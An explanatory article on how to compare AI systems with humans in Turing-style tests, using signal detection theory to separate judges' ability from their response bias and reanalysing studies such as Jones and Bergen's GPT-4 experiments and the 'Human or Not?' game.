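# How to compare AI systems with humans in tests of human-likeness, deception and persuasion

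## What it means to say an AI system matches humans

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with humans by giving both the same role and recording how other people respond. The oldest such comparison is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A person exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and decides who is human and who is a machine. Later experiments on deception and persuasion test whether people fall for an AI system's lies as readily as for a human's, and whether the system changes their minds as much as a human would. When a system does well, researchers usually say it "matches" humans, which can mean several things.

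*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) cites an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with a hidden partner. When the partner was GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, they judged it to be human in 54% of cases. Whether that is a high rate depends on how often the same people judged real humans to be human in the same kind of chat. The table shows three possibilities. Its last column gives overall accuracy, assuming that half of all partners are human. This is the average of the share of humans correctly identified and the share of AI partners correctly identified (46% in every row).

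| Real humans called human | AI called human | Gap | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 36 points | 68% |
| 67% | 54% | 13 points | 56.5% |
| 54% | 54% | none | 50% |

If judges think an AI is human 54% of the time but correctly identify real humans 90% of the time, the AI falls far short of matching humans. If the rate for humans is also 54%, the judges are doing no better than chance at telling the two apart. In the actual experiment, the rate was 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for humans, so GPT-4 was hard to spot but still seemed human less often than the humans did.

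Rahimov and colleagues interpret the 54% differently. By their logic, a machine should never score above 50% in a Turing test, and a higher score means that something was wrong with the experiment. That argument has some merit when people must pick the human out of a pair, but none when they meet one partner at a time. In that format 50% is not a meaningful limit, because trusting people may call 80% of all their partners human, including the machines, while suspicious people may call only 20% human.

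The *judge* is the person or program that decides whether a partner is human or AI. The *witness*, a term Turing used, is the hidden human or AI system being judged. The *human baseline* is the result that humans get in the same role and under the same conditions as the AI system; the table gives it in the first column. *Response bias* is a judge's tendency to favour one answer regardless of the evidence. The *base rate* is the true share of humans among the witnesses.

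A judge's bias can look like skill when most witnesses are of one kind. If nine witnesses in ten are machines, a judge who always answers "machine" is right 90% of the time without being able to tell machines from humans. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of the judge's ability to tell them apart (d′) and bias toward one answer (the criterion). Ability and bias can't be separated if a test has no human witnesses. Rahimov and colleagues ran a two-minute test in which the partner was always an AI, and they left out chats between humans as irrelevant to their purpose. Without those chats, nobody can tell whether a participant who answered "human" was fooled by the AI or would have said the same of any partner.

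### Turing's question

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game played only by people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator and answer questions by teleprinter, so that their voices don't reveal which is which. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same.

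In Turing's imitation game, a machine takes the man's part in a game between a man and a woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often when the game is played like this" as when a man and a woman play. He was comparing two error rates, and he gave no number for either. The machine has to fool the interrogator as often as men do, whether that is in 40% of games or 15%.

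Scholars disagree about the role of the man and the woman in Turing's imitation game. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, calls their game a red herring, and some commentators infer that the machine has to impersonate a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, points out that a man plays the machine's opponent in a later passage, which is evidence against that inference. In Copeland's account, the man–woman game supplies the error rate that the machine must equal. This reading fits Turing's wording best, since "as often" requires a rate for comparison. It also makes Turing's baseline different from the modern one, because his human is a man pretending to be a woman, whereas the human witnesses in modern experiments generally play themselves.

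*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) makes an impostor part of the test again. The interrogator chats with someone they know and with an impersonator who pretends to be that person. To set a human baseline, ten groups of three people who knew one another played the game without a machine. The researchers then built an AI system on ten years of one author's private messages and had it impersonate that author to friends and colleagues, who picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system played the author and a friend played the impersonator, and interrogators chose the system in seven. The design is more useful than the results, because with so few rounds neither result can be distinguished from chance, as the paper acknowledges.

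Matching humans in Turing's sense is different from performing tasks well. In one of his sample exchanges, the reply to "Add 34957 to 70764" comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. He also conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but still lose the imitation game because its way of thinking is so different from a man's.

### The prediction about five minutes and 70 per cent

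The number people usually attach to the test comes from a prediction Turing makes later in the paper. He believes that in about fifty years computers will play the game well enough that an average interrogator will have at most a 70% chance of correctly saying which is which after five minutes of questioning. The interrogator would therefore be wrong at least 30% of the time, and many later writers took that as the pass mark. In 2014 Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who had organised a contest with a 30% pass mark, reported that Eugene Goostman, a program simulating the conversation of a 13-year-old boy, had convinced 33% of its judges that it was human. Copeland replied in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* that Turing had made a forecast about progress, and had not expected a program to pass before 2050 at the earliest.

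The case against the 30% rule is strong. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, can still tell the machine from the human. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) makes this point and adds that ELIZA, a simple chat program of the 1960s, had arguably fulfilled Turing's prediction decades early. *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* dismisses the prediction as a "throwaway remark". Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, recalls that in a 1952 radio discussion Turing put success "at least 100 years" away if judges could ask anything they liked. If he had regarded the 30% rule as the pass mark, he would have been contradicting the forecast he had published two years earlier.

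It is less clear what the pass mark should be instead. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2011), in *Inverting the Turing Test*, says that Turing understood the test to have no time limit and a threshold of statistical indistinguishability, meaning that judges do no better than chance. That standard is sensible, but it differs slightly from Turing's 1950 question. The two match only if men fool interrogators in half of their games. A machine that fools 35% of interrogators passes under the 30% rule and, given enough games, fails under Shieber's standard. Under Turing's wording, nobody can tell whether it passes until someone has run the game with a man and a woman. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, concludes that there is no such thing as "the" Turing test, only various tests that resemble it.

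### Humans taken for machines

The baseline would matter less if judges always recognised a human when they met one. They don't, and the early contests are full of examples. The best known comes from the first Loebner Prize, a competition for chat programs held in Boston in November 1991. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describes the event, at which he was a referee. Ten judges from the general public spent about seven minutes with each of eight witnesses, six programs and two humans, and each witness kept to one announced topic. Cynthia Clay's topic was Shakespeare. Three judges classed her as a computer, at least one of them on the ground that no human would know that much about Shakespeare. (Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted two such judges.)

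Five judges classed the winning program as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so it didn't seem out of place when it changed the subject or repeated a judge's own sentence with the pronouns swapped. By Shieber's count, the program scored 50% and a real human scored 70%. The program therefore passed a Turing test in 1991 by the 30% rule, although computer experts could readily pick out all six programs.

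The base rate also caused trouble. The organisers told the judges that at least two witnesses were human. Each judge ranked the witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between machines and people. Computer failures then shut out the other human participants, leaving exactly two. A judge who placed Clay among the machines therefore had to place a program among the humans or break the rule. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the eight cases in which a judge took a program for a human. Epstein answered that two judges had ignored the rule anyway, and that it could have forced the mistake in only two cases. Few cases were in dispute, but they show how an instruction about the number of humans can raise a program's score.

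For the 2008 contest, the organisers hid 24 pairs of humans among the human–machine pairs. Shah and Warwick, in *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue*, print the transcript in which one judge mistook an international student for a machine. They call this mistake the confederate effect, after the contest's name for its hidden humans. The judge gave the student 60 out of 100 for conversational ability because the student had "missed some questions". Shah and Warwick suggest that cultural differences may have influenced the judge, since the student tended to ask questions instead of answering them. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* collects more such transcripts, from tests at Bletchley Park in June 2012. The 2008 pairs also hint at Turing's own baseline. In 12 of the 24, the judge got the sex of at least one human wrong, although the organisers had asked everyone to be themselves.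 This is not the error rate that Turing asked about, because the judge could be wrong about either human in a pair, but it suggests that a man trying to pass as a woman might do rather well.

In his 1952 broadcast, which Shah and Warwick quote, Turing wanted each jury to judge many times and sometimes to face a real man, to stop its members from saying "It must be a machine" every time. Including real humans among the witnesses exposes response bias without removing it, because a jury that calls every witness a machine will misidentify the humans.

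### Three claims behind one word

Saying that an AI system matches humans may mean that judges cannot tell the two apart, or that judges call the AI human as often as they call real humans human. It may also mean that the AI has the same effect on people as a human does, whether or not they think it is human.

People can tell an AI system from a human and still mislabel which is which, and this is most visible when they pick the AI as the human more than half the time. In Jones and Bergen (2025), participants talked for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time and then said which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, significantly more often than the real human. People who cannot tell the difference would choose the AI about half the time, so these participants were responding to a real difference but attaching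 the wrong label to it. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, which had the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. That is closer to indistinguishable, though a difference can exist without reaching significance.

An average can also hide judges' ability to tell the AI from a human. If fifty judges spot the AI every time and fifty others pick it as the human every time, the AI wins half of its games, the same share we would expect if all hundred judges were guessing.

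Having the same effect on people as a human does is different from seeming human, so evidence of human-likeness is not evidence of persuasive power, or the reverse. A reader may change their mind because of an essay they know an AI system wrote, and a chatbot that everyone takes for a human may convince nobody.

### Where the evidence comes from

In a single-stimulus design, the judge meets one candidate at a time and says "human" or "AI". The 54% comes from an experiment of this type, and it needs to be compared with how often judges say "human" when the candidate is a person. Rapaport reports the criticism that the one-candidate test lacks a control, and replies that other people serve as an implicit one. That may be true of how we react to chatbots in daily life, but an implicit control doesn't provide a percentage to compare with the AI's.

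In a two-alternative forced choice, the judge meets one human and one AI and must say which is which. A judge's general suspicion that participants are AIs does little to distort the result, because the judge has to call one of the two human. Researchers usually report the AI's win rate, which is the share of rounds in which judges choose it as the human. Random guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

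Other studies use recorded material, such as faces, voices, images or the text of old conversations. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests*, gave transcripts of earlier Turing tests to human readers and two language models and asked them to judge whether each witness was human or AI. Recorded material can be shown to all judges in identical form, but they cannot ask their own questions.

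In a randomised persuasion experiment, researchers assign people to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group that nobody tries to persuade. Nobody has to guess who is human. The persuasive effect is the change in attitude or behaviour compared with the control group. The human baseline is the effect the human persuaders achieve, so it depends on who they are, how much they know about the subject and what they stand to gain.

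## How signal detection theory separates ability from leaning

Signal detection theory is a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions that people make on uncertain evidence. Researchers developed it in the 1950s while studying how well people detect faint signals, and have since applied it to memory, medical diagnosis and airport baggage screening.

### The judge's impression and the cut-off

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the model with someone on a foggy street who has to decide whether a person is approaching. Footsteps, a vague outline and a trace of perfume add up to one overall strength of evidence, which is usually higher when somebody is there but varies from one occasion to the next. In an imitation game, the evidence is the conversation. Suppose each conversation leaves the judge with an overall impression of how human the witness seems, which we could mark as a point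 on a line, with more human impressions further to the right.

Human witnesses would fall at different points, since one might tell a good story about her landlord while another answers "idk" to everything. If the impressions they make form a bell curve (a normal distribution), most are near the average and few are far from it. The impressions the AI witnesses make form a second curve. When the AI is slightly less convincing than the humans, its curve sits slightly to the left of theirs and the two overlap heavily. An impression in the overlap could have come from either kind of witness, so even a careful judge will make mistakes.

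The judge answers "human" when an impression falls to the right of a cut-off and "AI" when it falls to the left. The hit rate, H, is the share of the human curve to the right of the cut-off. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the AI curve to the right of it, which many papers report as the AI's "pass rate". Moving the cut-off to the left raises both rates, and moving it to the right lowers both. H can rise while F falls only if something else, such as better questions, moves the curves further apart.

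In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same width. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. (About two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its average.) The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cut-off in the same units, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. The curves cross at that midpoint, so an impression there is equally likely to come from a human or an AI. If c is negative, the cut-off is to the left of the midpoint and the judge leans towards "human", while a positive c means a lean towards "AI".

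### Working back from two percentages

Nobody can observe these curves directly, and an experimenter has only H and F. They are enough, because a bell curve has a fixed shape. If a judge calls 50% of humans human, the cut-off must lie exactly at the average of the human curve. If the figure is 84%, the cut-off lies one standard deviation below the average, and if it is 97.7%, two. The function z does this conversion for any percentage. It is zero for 50%, positive above that and negative below, and spreadsheets have it built in (NORMSINV in Excel). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two formulas:

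d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The 67% for humans and 54% for GPT-4 come from *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). Since z(67%) is 0.44, the cut-off is 0.44 standard deviations below the average human. Since z(54%) is 0.10, it is 0.10 below the average GPT-4 witness. The average human is therefore 0.34 above the average GPT-4 witness, so d′ is 0.34. The midpoint between the two averages is 0.17 below the average human, and the cut-off is 0.27 below that midpoint, so c is −0.27.

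A d′ of 0.34 is small. It means the average human would seem more human than about 63% of the GPT-4 witnesses, where 50% would mean no difference. With a d′ of 1 the figure would be 84%, and with a d′ of 2, 98%. Each judge in this experiment had only one conversation, so both numbers describe the judges as a group, not any one judge's skill. Pooling judges in this way also introduces complications.

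Papers differ in what they treat as the signal. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) use the AI, so a "hit" is an AI correctly called AI. Treating the human as the signal instead would leave d′ unchanged but reverse the sign of c. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors also drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses its sign too. A reader who sees a criterion of +0.27 therefore has to check both conventions to tell whether the judges leaned towards answering "AI" or "human".

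The formulas don't work when a judge makes no mistakes of one kind, because z is infinite for 0% and 100%. The usual correction, which both of these papers apply, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of witnesses of each kind. With this correction, a judge who meets five humans and five AIs and gets all ten right has a d′ of about 2.8. A judge who gets everyone right with twenty of each has a d′ of about 4.0. When each judge sees only a handful of witnesses, individual scores depend a good deal on the correction.

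### The same ability with a different cut-off

The judges who called 67% of humans and 54% of GPT-4 witnesses human might play again after reading an alarming article about bots. The article doesn't help them tell the two apart, but it makes them want more evidence before they say "human". If their cut-off moves from 0.27 below the midpoint to 0.27 above it, they will call 46% of humans and 33% of GPT-4 witnesses human. GPT-4's "pass rate" will have fallen by 21 points, although neither the AI nor the judges' ability has changed. The table shows what happens at other cut-offs when d′ stays at 0.34.

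| Criterion (c) | Humans called human (H) | AI called human (F) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| −0.27 | 67% | 54% | 13 points |
| 0 | 57% | 43% | 14 points |
| +0.27 | 46% | 33% | 13 points |
| +1.00 | 20% | 12% | 8 points |

An AI of fixed quality can thus have a pass rate of 80% or 12%. The gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate varies much less, but it shrinks when judges lean hard in either direction. Stanislaw and Todorov list this gap among the measures that mix ability with leaning, along with each rate on its own and the percentage of correct answers. The gap is a reasonable stand-in for d′ when cut-offs are near the middle. It misleads when one group of judges leans strongly and another doesn't, because the second group will look more skilful than it is.

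### What moves the cut-off

Judges have good reasons to lean toward one answer, such as the base rate. If nearly everyone in a chat room is human, a partner who seems slightly odd is probably still human.

The theory gives the best cut-off for any base rate. At each point on the line, the height of the human curve divided by the height of the AI curve tells us how strongly that impression favours "human". This number is the *likelihood ratio*. For two bell curves of equal width, its natural logarithm (ln) is simply d′ multiplied by the distance from the midpoint. A judge who wants to be right as often as possible should say "human" whenever this evidence outweighs the prior odds that the witness is an AI. That happens to the right of the point

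best c = ln(P(AI) / P(human)) / d′

where P(AI) and P(human) are the shares of the two kinds of witness. (Landy counts from the average of what would here be the AI curve, so his version of the formula has an extra d′/2.) With equal numbers of humans and AIs the logarithm is zero, and the best cut-off is the midpoint.

If there are three humans for every AI and d′ is still 0.34, the best criterion is about −3.2, which is the logarithm of one third (−1.10) divided by 0.34. A judge with this criterion calls 99.97% of the humans and 99.9% of the AIs human. This is the right policy, even though it looks like complete gullibility, because the judge is correct 75% of the time. The judges with a criterion of −0.27 would be correct 62% of the time with the same mix of witnesses.

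The cut-off is so extreme because the evidence is so weak. If d′ were 2, the criterion at the same base rate would be only −0.55, and the judge would still catch about two thirds of the AIs. As AI systems become harder to distinguish from humans, a sensible judge relies more on beliefs about who is likely to be in the conversation and less on what the witness types. This will make it hard to compare pass rates from experiments that have different base rates or give judges different hints about them.

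Payoffs work in the same way. If calling a human a machine is twice as bad as being fooled by a machine, the best criterion with d′ at 0.34 and equal numbers of humans and machines is about −2.0, and the AI "passes" 97% of the time. An AI could therefore get a very high pass rate just because the judge is anxious not to insult anybody. Landy uses a baggage screener to illustrate conflicting pressures. Missing a bomb is catastrophic, which favours treating every bag as suspect, but bombs are very rare, which favours letting bags through.

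According to Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, people in most studies respond to these pressures by moving their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough. Chen and Rahnev illustrate this in *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, using a task that matches the model exactly. Participants saw a whole number and said which of two bell curves it came from. The curves had averages of 120 and 140 and a standard deviation of 20, so d′ was 1 for anyone who made full use of the numbers.

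When a cue told participants that the higher curve was three times as likely, they chose it 78% of the time. When the lower curve was three times as likely, they chose the higher one 23% of the time. The best cut-offs would have produced 89% and 11%. Participants who ignored the cues would still have chosen the higher curve 60% and 40% of the time, because high numbers came up more often when that curve was favoured. A threefold reward for correct answers about one curve should move the cut-off just as far, and the ideal figures were 84% and 16%. Participants actually chose the higher curve 60% of the time when it carried the larger reward and 42% when the lower curve did. If imitation games are similar, judges' beliefs about how many bots are around will affect pass rates more than any prize will.

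Jones and Bergen told their judges only that the partner would be a human or an AI. Only 101 of the 402 conversations were with humans, because the experiment included GPT-3.5 and ELIZA as well as GPT-4. A judge who always said "AI" would have been right 75% of the time, while the published pass rates imply that the actual judges were right about 60% of the time. The judges had no way to know the proportions, so the lower figure doesn't mean they judged badly. The gap shows how much a different instruction could have changed GPT-4's 54% pass rate.

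### Does ability really stay put?

The separation is useful only if d′ stays the same when the cut-off moves. Kornbrot reports that it does in a very large number of perception and memory experiments in which researchers changed the rewards or the base rate but kept the task the same. When researchers instead derive the cut-offs from confidence ratings, estimates of sensitivity generally depend somewhat on the rating.

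Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight language models, each before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant, whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Laubrock told the models in one version of the prompt that about 20% of the texts were AI-generated, and in another that 80% were. Across 72 comparisons, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14. Whenever the criterion moved, it moved towards "AI". In the 24 comparisons where it didn't move, the model was already giving nearly every text the same answer.

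This supports the view that the separation holds approximately. The changes in d′ had no consistent direction, but in 28 of the 72 comparisons they were too large to be explained by chance in the choice of texts. A difference of 0.14 would also matter for GPT-4, whose total distance from the humans was 0.34.

The AI judges differed from people in how far their preferences shifted. Laubrock compared the shift in each model's preference for "AI" with the shift that would be ideal if the stated shares were true. Before assistant training, the models shifted by 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. After training, five of the six shifted 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as the ideal. When a language model is used as a judge, a remark about the base rate is likely to have a large effect on its answers.

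### The ROC curve and what confidence adds

Every row of the table above describes the same ability. Plotting H against F for all possible cut-offs gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. It runs from the corner where the judge never says "human" to the one where the judge always does. The judge's ability, d′, determines the shape of the curve, and leaning determines the judge's place along it. When d′ is zero, the curve is a straight diagonal because H and F are always equal. The larger d′ is, the more the curve bows towards the corner where H is 100% and F is 0%.

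The area under the curve measures a judge's ability across all cut-offs. It is 0.5 for a judge who can't tell humans from AIs, 1 for a perfect judge, and about 0.595 for a d′ of 0.34. It also equals the share of correct choices we would expect if the judge saw a human and an AI side by side and picked the one that seemed more human. Researchers can therefore use it to compare experiments that show judges one participant at a time with experiments that show them pairs.

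We cannot tell from a single pair of rates whether the curves have the same width. The equal-width model has two adjustable numbers, d′ and c, so it fits any pair of rates perfectly. Stanislaw and Todorov single out equal width as the more doubtful of the model's two assumptions (the other is that the curves are normal). In imitation games, the human curve could easily be wider, because the human witnesses are different people with different moods and typing habits, while the AI witnesses may all be one model with one set of instructions.

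Suppose the human curve is one and a half times as wide as the AI curve. We can still place the two curves so that the judges recognise 67% of the humans and pass 54% of the AI witnesses as human. If the judges then become stricter until the AI pass rate falls to 33%, they will still recognise 53% of the humans, not the 46% in the table. Someone using the standard formula would calculate that d′ had risen from 0.34 to 0.52 and wrongly conclude that the judges had improved, though neither the witnesses nor the judges' discernment had changed. A modest difference in d′ between two groups with very different leanings is therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability.

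Researchers can use confidence ratings to check whether the two curves are equally wide. Landy describes the procedure for a five-point scale, which in an imitation game might run from "sure it's an AI" to "sure it's human". The researcher first counts only the top rating as "human" and works out H and F, then repeats this for the top two, top three and top four ratings. This gives four points on the ROC curve from one set of judgments, as if the judges had repeated the experiment with four different cut-offs. If both curves are bell-shaped, converting each rate with z and plotting the results gives a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation of the AI curve divided by that of the human curve. A slope of 1 supports the equal-width model. In the example above, the slope would be two thirds.

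Jones and Bergen collected the necessary confidence ratings, with a slider from 0 to 100 next to the verdict. Under the simplest model, if judges base their confidence on how far an impression lies from the cut-off, in either direction, their confident verdicts should be more accurate than their hesitant ones. This was true for ELIZA and, less clearly, for the GPT models, but confident verdicts about human witnesses were less accurate than hesitant ones. That result doesn't refute the model, because each group had only about a hundred conversations and judges may need less evidence to feel sure of "AI" than to feel sure of "human". It is still a reason to fit the whole curve before relying heavily on a d′ calculated from a single pair of rates.

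"Not sure" answers can serve the same purpose. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* let participants say that a teammate was AI, that it was human, or that they weren't sure, but left the unsure answers out when calculating d′. Its d′ therefore covers only the cases in which people chose AI or human. Treating "not sure" as the middle of a three-point scale would keep every answer and give two points on the curve.

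Confidence data can also test whether the judge's impression is graded. In the rival threshold models, the judge is in one of two states, depending on whether the witness has given itself away, and sometimes answers against that state. This is plausible for a Turing test, where one bizarre reply can settle the matter. Threshold models predict an ROC made of straight segments instead of a smooth curve. In research on memory, *You Cannot "Count" How Many Items People Remember in Visual Working Memory* found from confidence reports that memories vary continuously in strength, which favours the graded model, but impressions of humanness need to be tested separately.

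Balakrishnan and colleagues argued that the standard measures of sensitivity and bias are fatally flawed. Kornbrot reanalysed one of Balakrishnan's data sets, in which four people judged the lengths of lines and rated their confidence. Measures based on the area under the ROC, which need no assumption about the shape of the curve, were the most consistent. The results still supported separating ability from leaning, and every measure except one of Balakrishnan's showed that people could shift their leaning at will. Four people is a small sample, but it is reasonable to report the area as well as d′ when confidence ratings are available.

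### Why the criterion does not explain the leaning

A criterion of −0.27 could come from the judges' perception or from their attitude, for instance that they were trusting or polite, and the calculation can't separate the two. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrate this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards than inwards. They simulated observers who called a line "long" if it seemed longer than 6 centimetres. The tails changed how long the lines seemed but didn't change that rule, yet the illusion affected c and not d′.

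Only the cut-off's position relative to the curves affects the answers, so sliding both curves to the right has exactly the same effect on H and F as sliding the cut-off to the left. In an imitation game, judges might say "human" more often because they demand less evidence, or because something about the set-up, such as a chat window that looks like a familiar messaging app, makes every witness seem more human. Jones and Bergen suggest that people recognise only 67% of humans because they have come to expect more of AI systems. That is plausible, but researchers can't confirm it from the rates alone. They would have to vary the judges' expectations and see what happened.

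The criterion also depends on which AI the judges face, because it is measured from the midpoint between the human and AI curves. ELIZA had a pass rate of 22% in the same experiment. Combined with the 67% for humans, this gives a d′ of 1.21 and a criterion of +0.17. The judges were assigned at random and didn't know which program they might meet, so there is no reason to think that they used a different cut-off for ELIZA than for GPT-4. The cut-off is 0.44 below the human average in both calculations. The criterion is higher for ELIZA because its curve is much further to the left than GPT-4's, which moves the midpoint, so the positive value is not evidence that judges leaned towards "AI". To compare leanings across several AI systems, it is better to measure the cut-off from the human average, which is the same for all of them.

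Researchers also need human witnesses to verify claims of progress. Suppose a new model has a pass rate of 70% next year, against GPT-4's 54%. The model may seem more human to judges by 0.42 standard deviations, or the judges may have lowered their cut-off by the same amount. If they still recognise 67% of humans as human, the model has improved and slightly overtaken humans. If they now recognise 81%, they have become more lenient and the model is no more humanlike than GPT-4. An experiment with only AI witnesses would give a pass rate of 70% in both cases.

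### Is humanness a single dimension?

One objection is that "how human a witness seems" is not a single quantity, since a witness can be funny but ignorant, or quick but cold. The reasons judges gave in Jones and Bergen support this. They included spelling mistakes, tone, personality and knowledge, and the same feature could count either way. An informal tone was among the most frequent reasons for saying "human", and being too informal was among the most frequent for saying "AI".

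The line in the model stands for the strength of the evidence, not a trait of the witness. A judge who must choose between two answers has to reduce the evidence somehow. However many cues there are, an ideal judge needs only one number, the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the whole conversation would be with a human than with an AI. Landy notes that this holds whatever shape the curves have. The ratio can also account for informality, since some slang makes a human more likely but a great deal makes an AI with a persona more likely. The evidence for a human therefore first rises and then falls as slang increases.

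The reply justifies using one number for one judge in one setting. The number's values may still not form bell curves, which again has to be checked with confidence ratings, and real judges may not weigh the cues well. Two judges may also rank witnesses differently, one by warmth and the other by typing errors.

A d′ measured in one setting may not apply in another. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the internal states of language models to separate human from AI newspaper articles, then applied them unchanged to short chat messages. For the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, the classifiers tended to get the chat messages the wrong way round, with median d′ values around −0.5, because features that indicated AI writing in the articles indicated human writing in the chats.

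The models' own answers could also be the wrong way round. The assistant version of Qwen3 had a d′ of −1.01 for the newspaper articles, so its preference for the answer "AI" was generally stronger for the human articles than for the AI ones. Stanislaw and Todorov note that a negative d′ can arise by chance or from people mixing up the response buttons, but in Laubrock's study the model was using real differences between the texts and drawing the wrong conclusion from them. A leaning cannot produce this result, because it shifts the preference for all texts equally and leaves their order unchanged.

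## Imitation games with one hidden partner

In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs put a game called "Human or Not?" online, and more than 1.5 million people played it in the first month. A player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a bot, then guessed which it was. Messages were limited to 100 characters and players had 20 seconds to write each one, so most chats had four or five messages from each side (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, *Human or Not?*, 2023).

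The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2. Each played a character, such as a sassy production worker from Rio de Janeiro who was bad at maths, or Moses, who insisted that he had never had horns. Some had local news and weather in their prompts, and some left the chat if a player offended them.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of games, recognising 73% of their human partners and 60% of the bots. They took 27% of humans for bots, so they would have recognised 27% of the bots if they couldn't tell the difference. The 60% is well above that baseline, although the abstract calls it "not much higher than chance". Humans were judged human 73% of the time (H) and bots 40% of the time (F), which gives a d′ of 0.87 and a criterion of −0.18.

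Jannai and colleagues also liken the 68% to Turing's prediction of at most 70% correct identifications. But Turing's interrogator questioned a human and a machine together, and a d′ of 0.87 corresponds to picking the human out of such a pair about 73% of the time, slightly above Turing's 70%. The 68% also depends on how many partners were bots. It is a weighted average of players' accuracy with bots (60%) and with humans (73%), so about 38% of partners must have been bots. A player who always answered "human" would therefore have scored about 62%.

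The human baseline of 73% is probably somewhat lower than it would be if everyone had tried to seem human, because many players pretended to be bots. The designers had tried to discourage this by never telling players what their partner had guessed. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages written by humans, but partners still recognised as human 75% of the players who used them. Players fooled more partners by copying replies from bots they had met in earlier games.

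With so many games, the researchers could also compare players by how they behaved. Very polite players recognised 81% of humans but only 52% of bots. Their d′ is 0.93, no worse than average, and their criterion is −0.41, so their low score on bots reflects a greater readiness to answer "human" rather than poorer judgement. Rude players recognised 76% of humans and 64% of bots, which gives a d′ of 1.06 with an average criterion, so they were better at telling humans from bots. Provoking a partner may produce more revealing replies, or rude players may have had more practice.

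### GPT-4 on a public website and in the laboratory

Jones and Bergen gave their judges five minutes and separated the roles, so that one player asked the questions and the other, the witness, only had to seem human. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* they ran a public website with ELIZA and 45 other AI witnesses, which differed in their prompts, settings and underlying model. They had 4,730 games after exclusions. The most successful AI witness, called Dragon, was GPT-4 playing a sassy young person who made spelling mistakes and wasn't really trying to convince anyone. Judges called it human in 49.7% of 855 games, and called real humans human in 66% of 793. They called ELIZA human in 22% of its games, more often than any version of GPT-3.5, partly because some judges thought it was too bad to be a modern AI. With one prompt, they called GPT-4 human in only 6% of games, though there were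 just 18, so the pass rate depends on the prompt as much as the model.

For Dragon, d′ is 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.54 if we treat all games as independent. With practice, judges got better at recognising both humans and AIs, so they seem to have become better at telling them apart rather than more inclined towards one answer. In their first games, judges identified humans as human 63% of the time and Dragon as human 51% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.31.

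Jones and Bergen ran the 2024 experiment more rigorously, paying their judges and registering their hypotheses in advance. GPT-4, with a lightly edited Dragon prompt, scored 54%, compared with 67% for humans and 50% for GPT-3.5. ELIZA again scored 22%. GPT-4's d′ of 0.34 is close to the first-game figure from the website.

This result is less secure than it appears in the paper. The paper gives a significant difference between humans and GPT-4 (z = 2.42, p = 0.017), but its percentages and sample sizes correspond to 68 of 101 humans and 54 of 100 GPT-4 witnesses, which give z = 1.93 and p = 0.054. The published z matches a comparison of humans with GPT-3.5. The z of 4.11 reported for GPT-4 against ELIZA also matches GPT-3.5 against ELIZA, so the authors probably used the wrong comparisons. The 95% interval for d′ runs from about zero to 0.7. The website, with its far larger sample, provides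 better evidence that judges could tell GPT-4 from a human.

### What "chance" means when there is only one partner

Jones and Bergen registered two predictions for their 2024 study that are hard to reconcile: judges would be no better than chance at detecting GPT-4, and they would call humans human more often than they called GPT-4 human. Jones and Bergen tested the first prediction by checking whether GPT-4's pass rate differed from 50%. It didn't, so the paper's title says that people "cannot distinguish" GPT-4 from a human.

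Judges who meet one partner at a time are at chance when they call AIs human as often as they call humans human, whatever that rate is, so it is a mistake to treat 50% as chance. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) makes the same point in philosophical terms, describing the Turing test as a test of indistinguishability, not misidentification.

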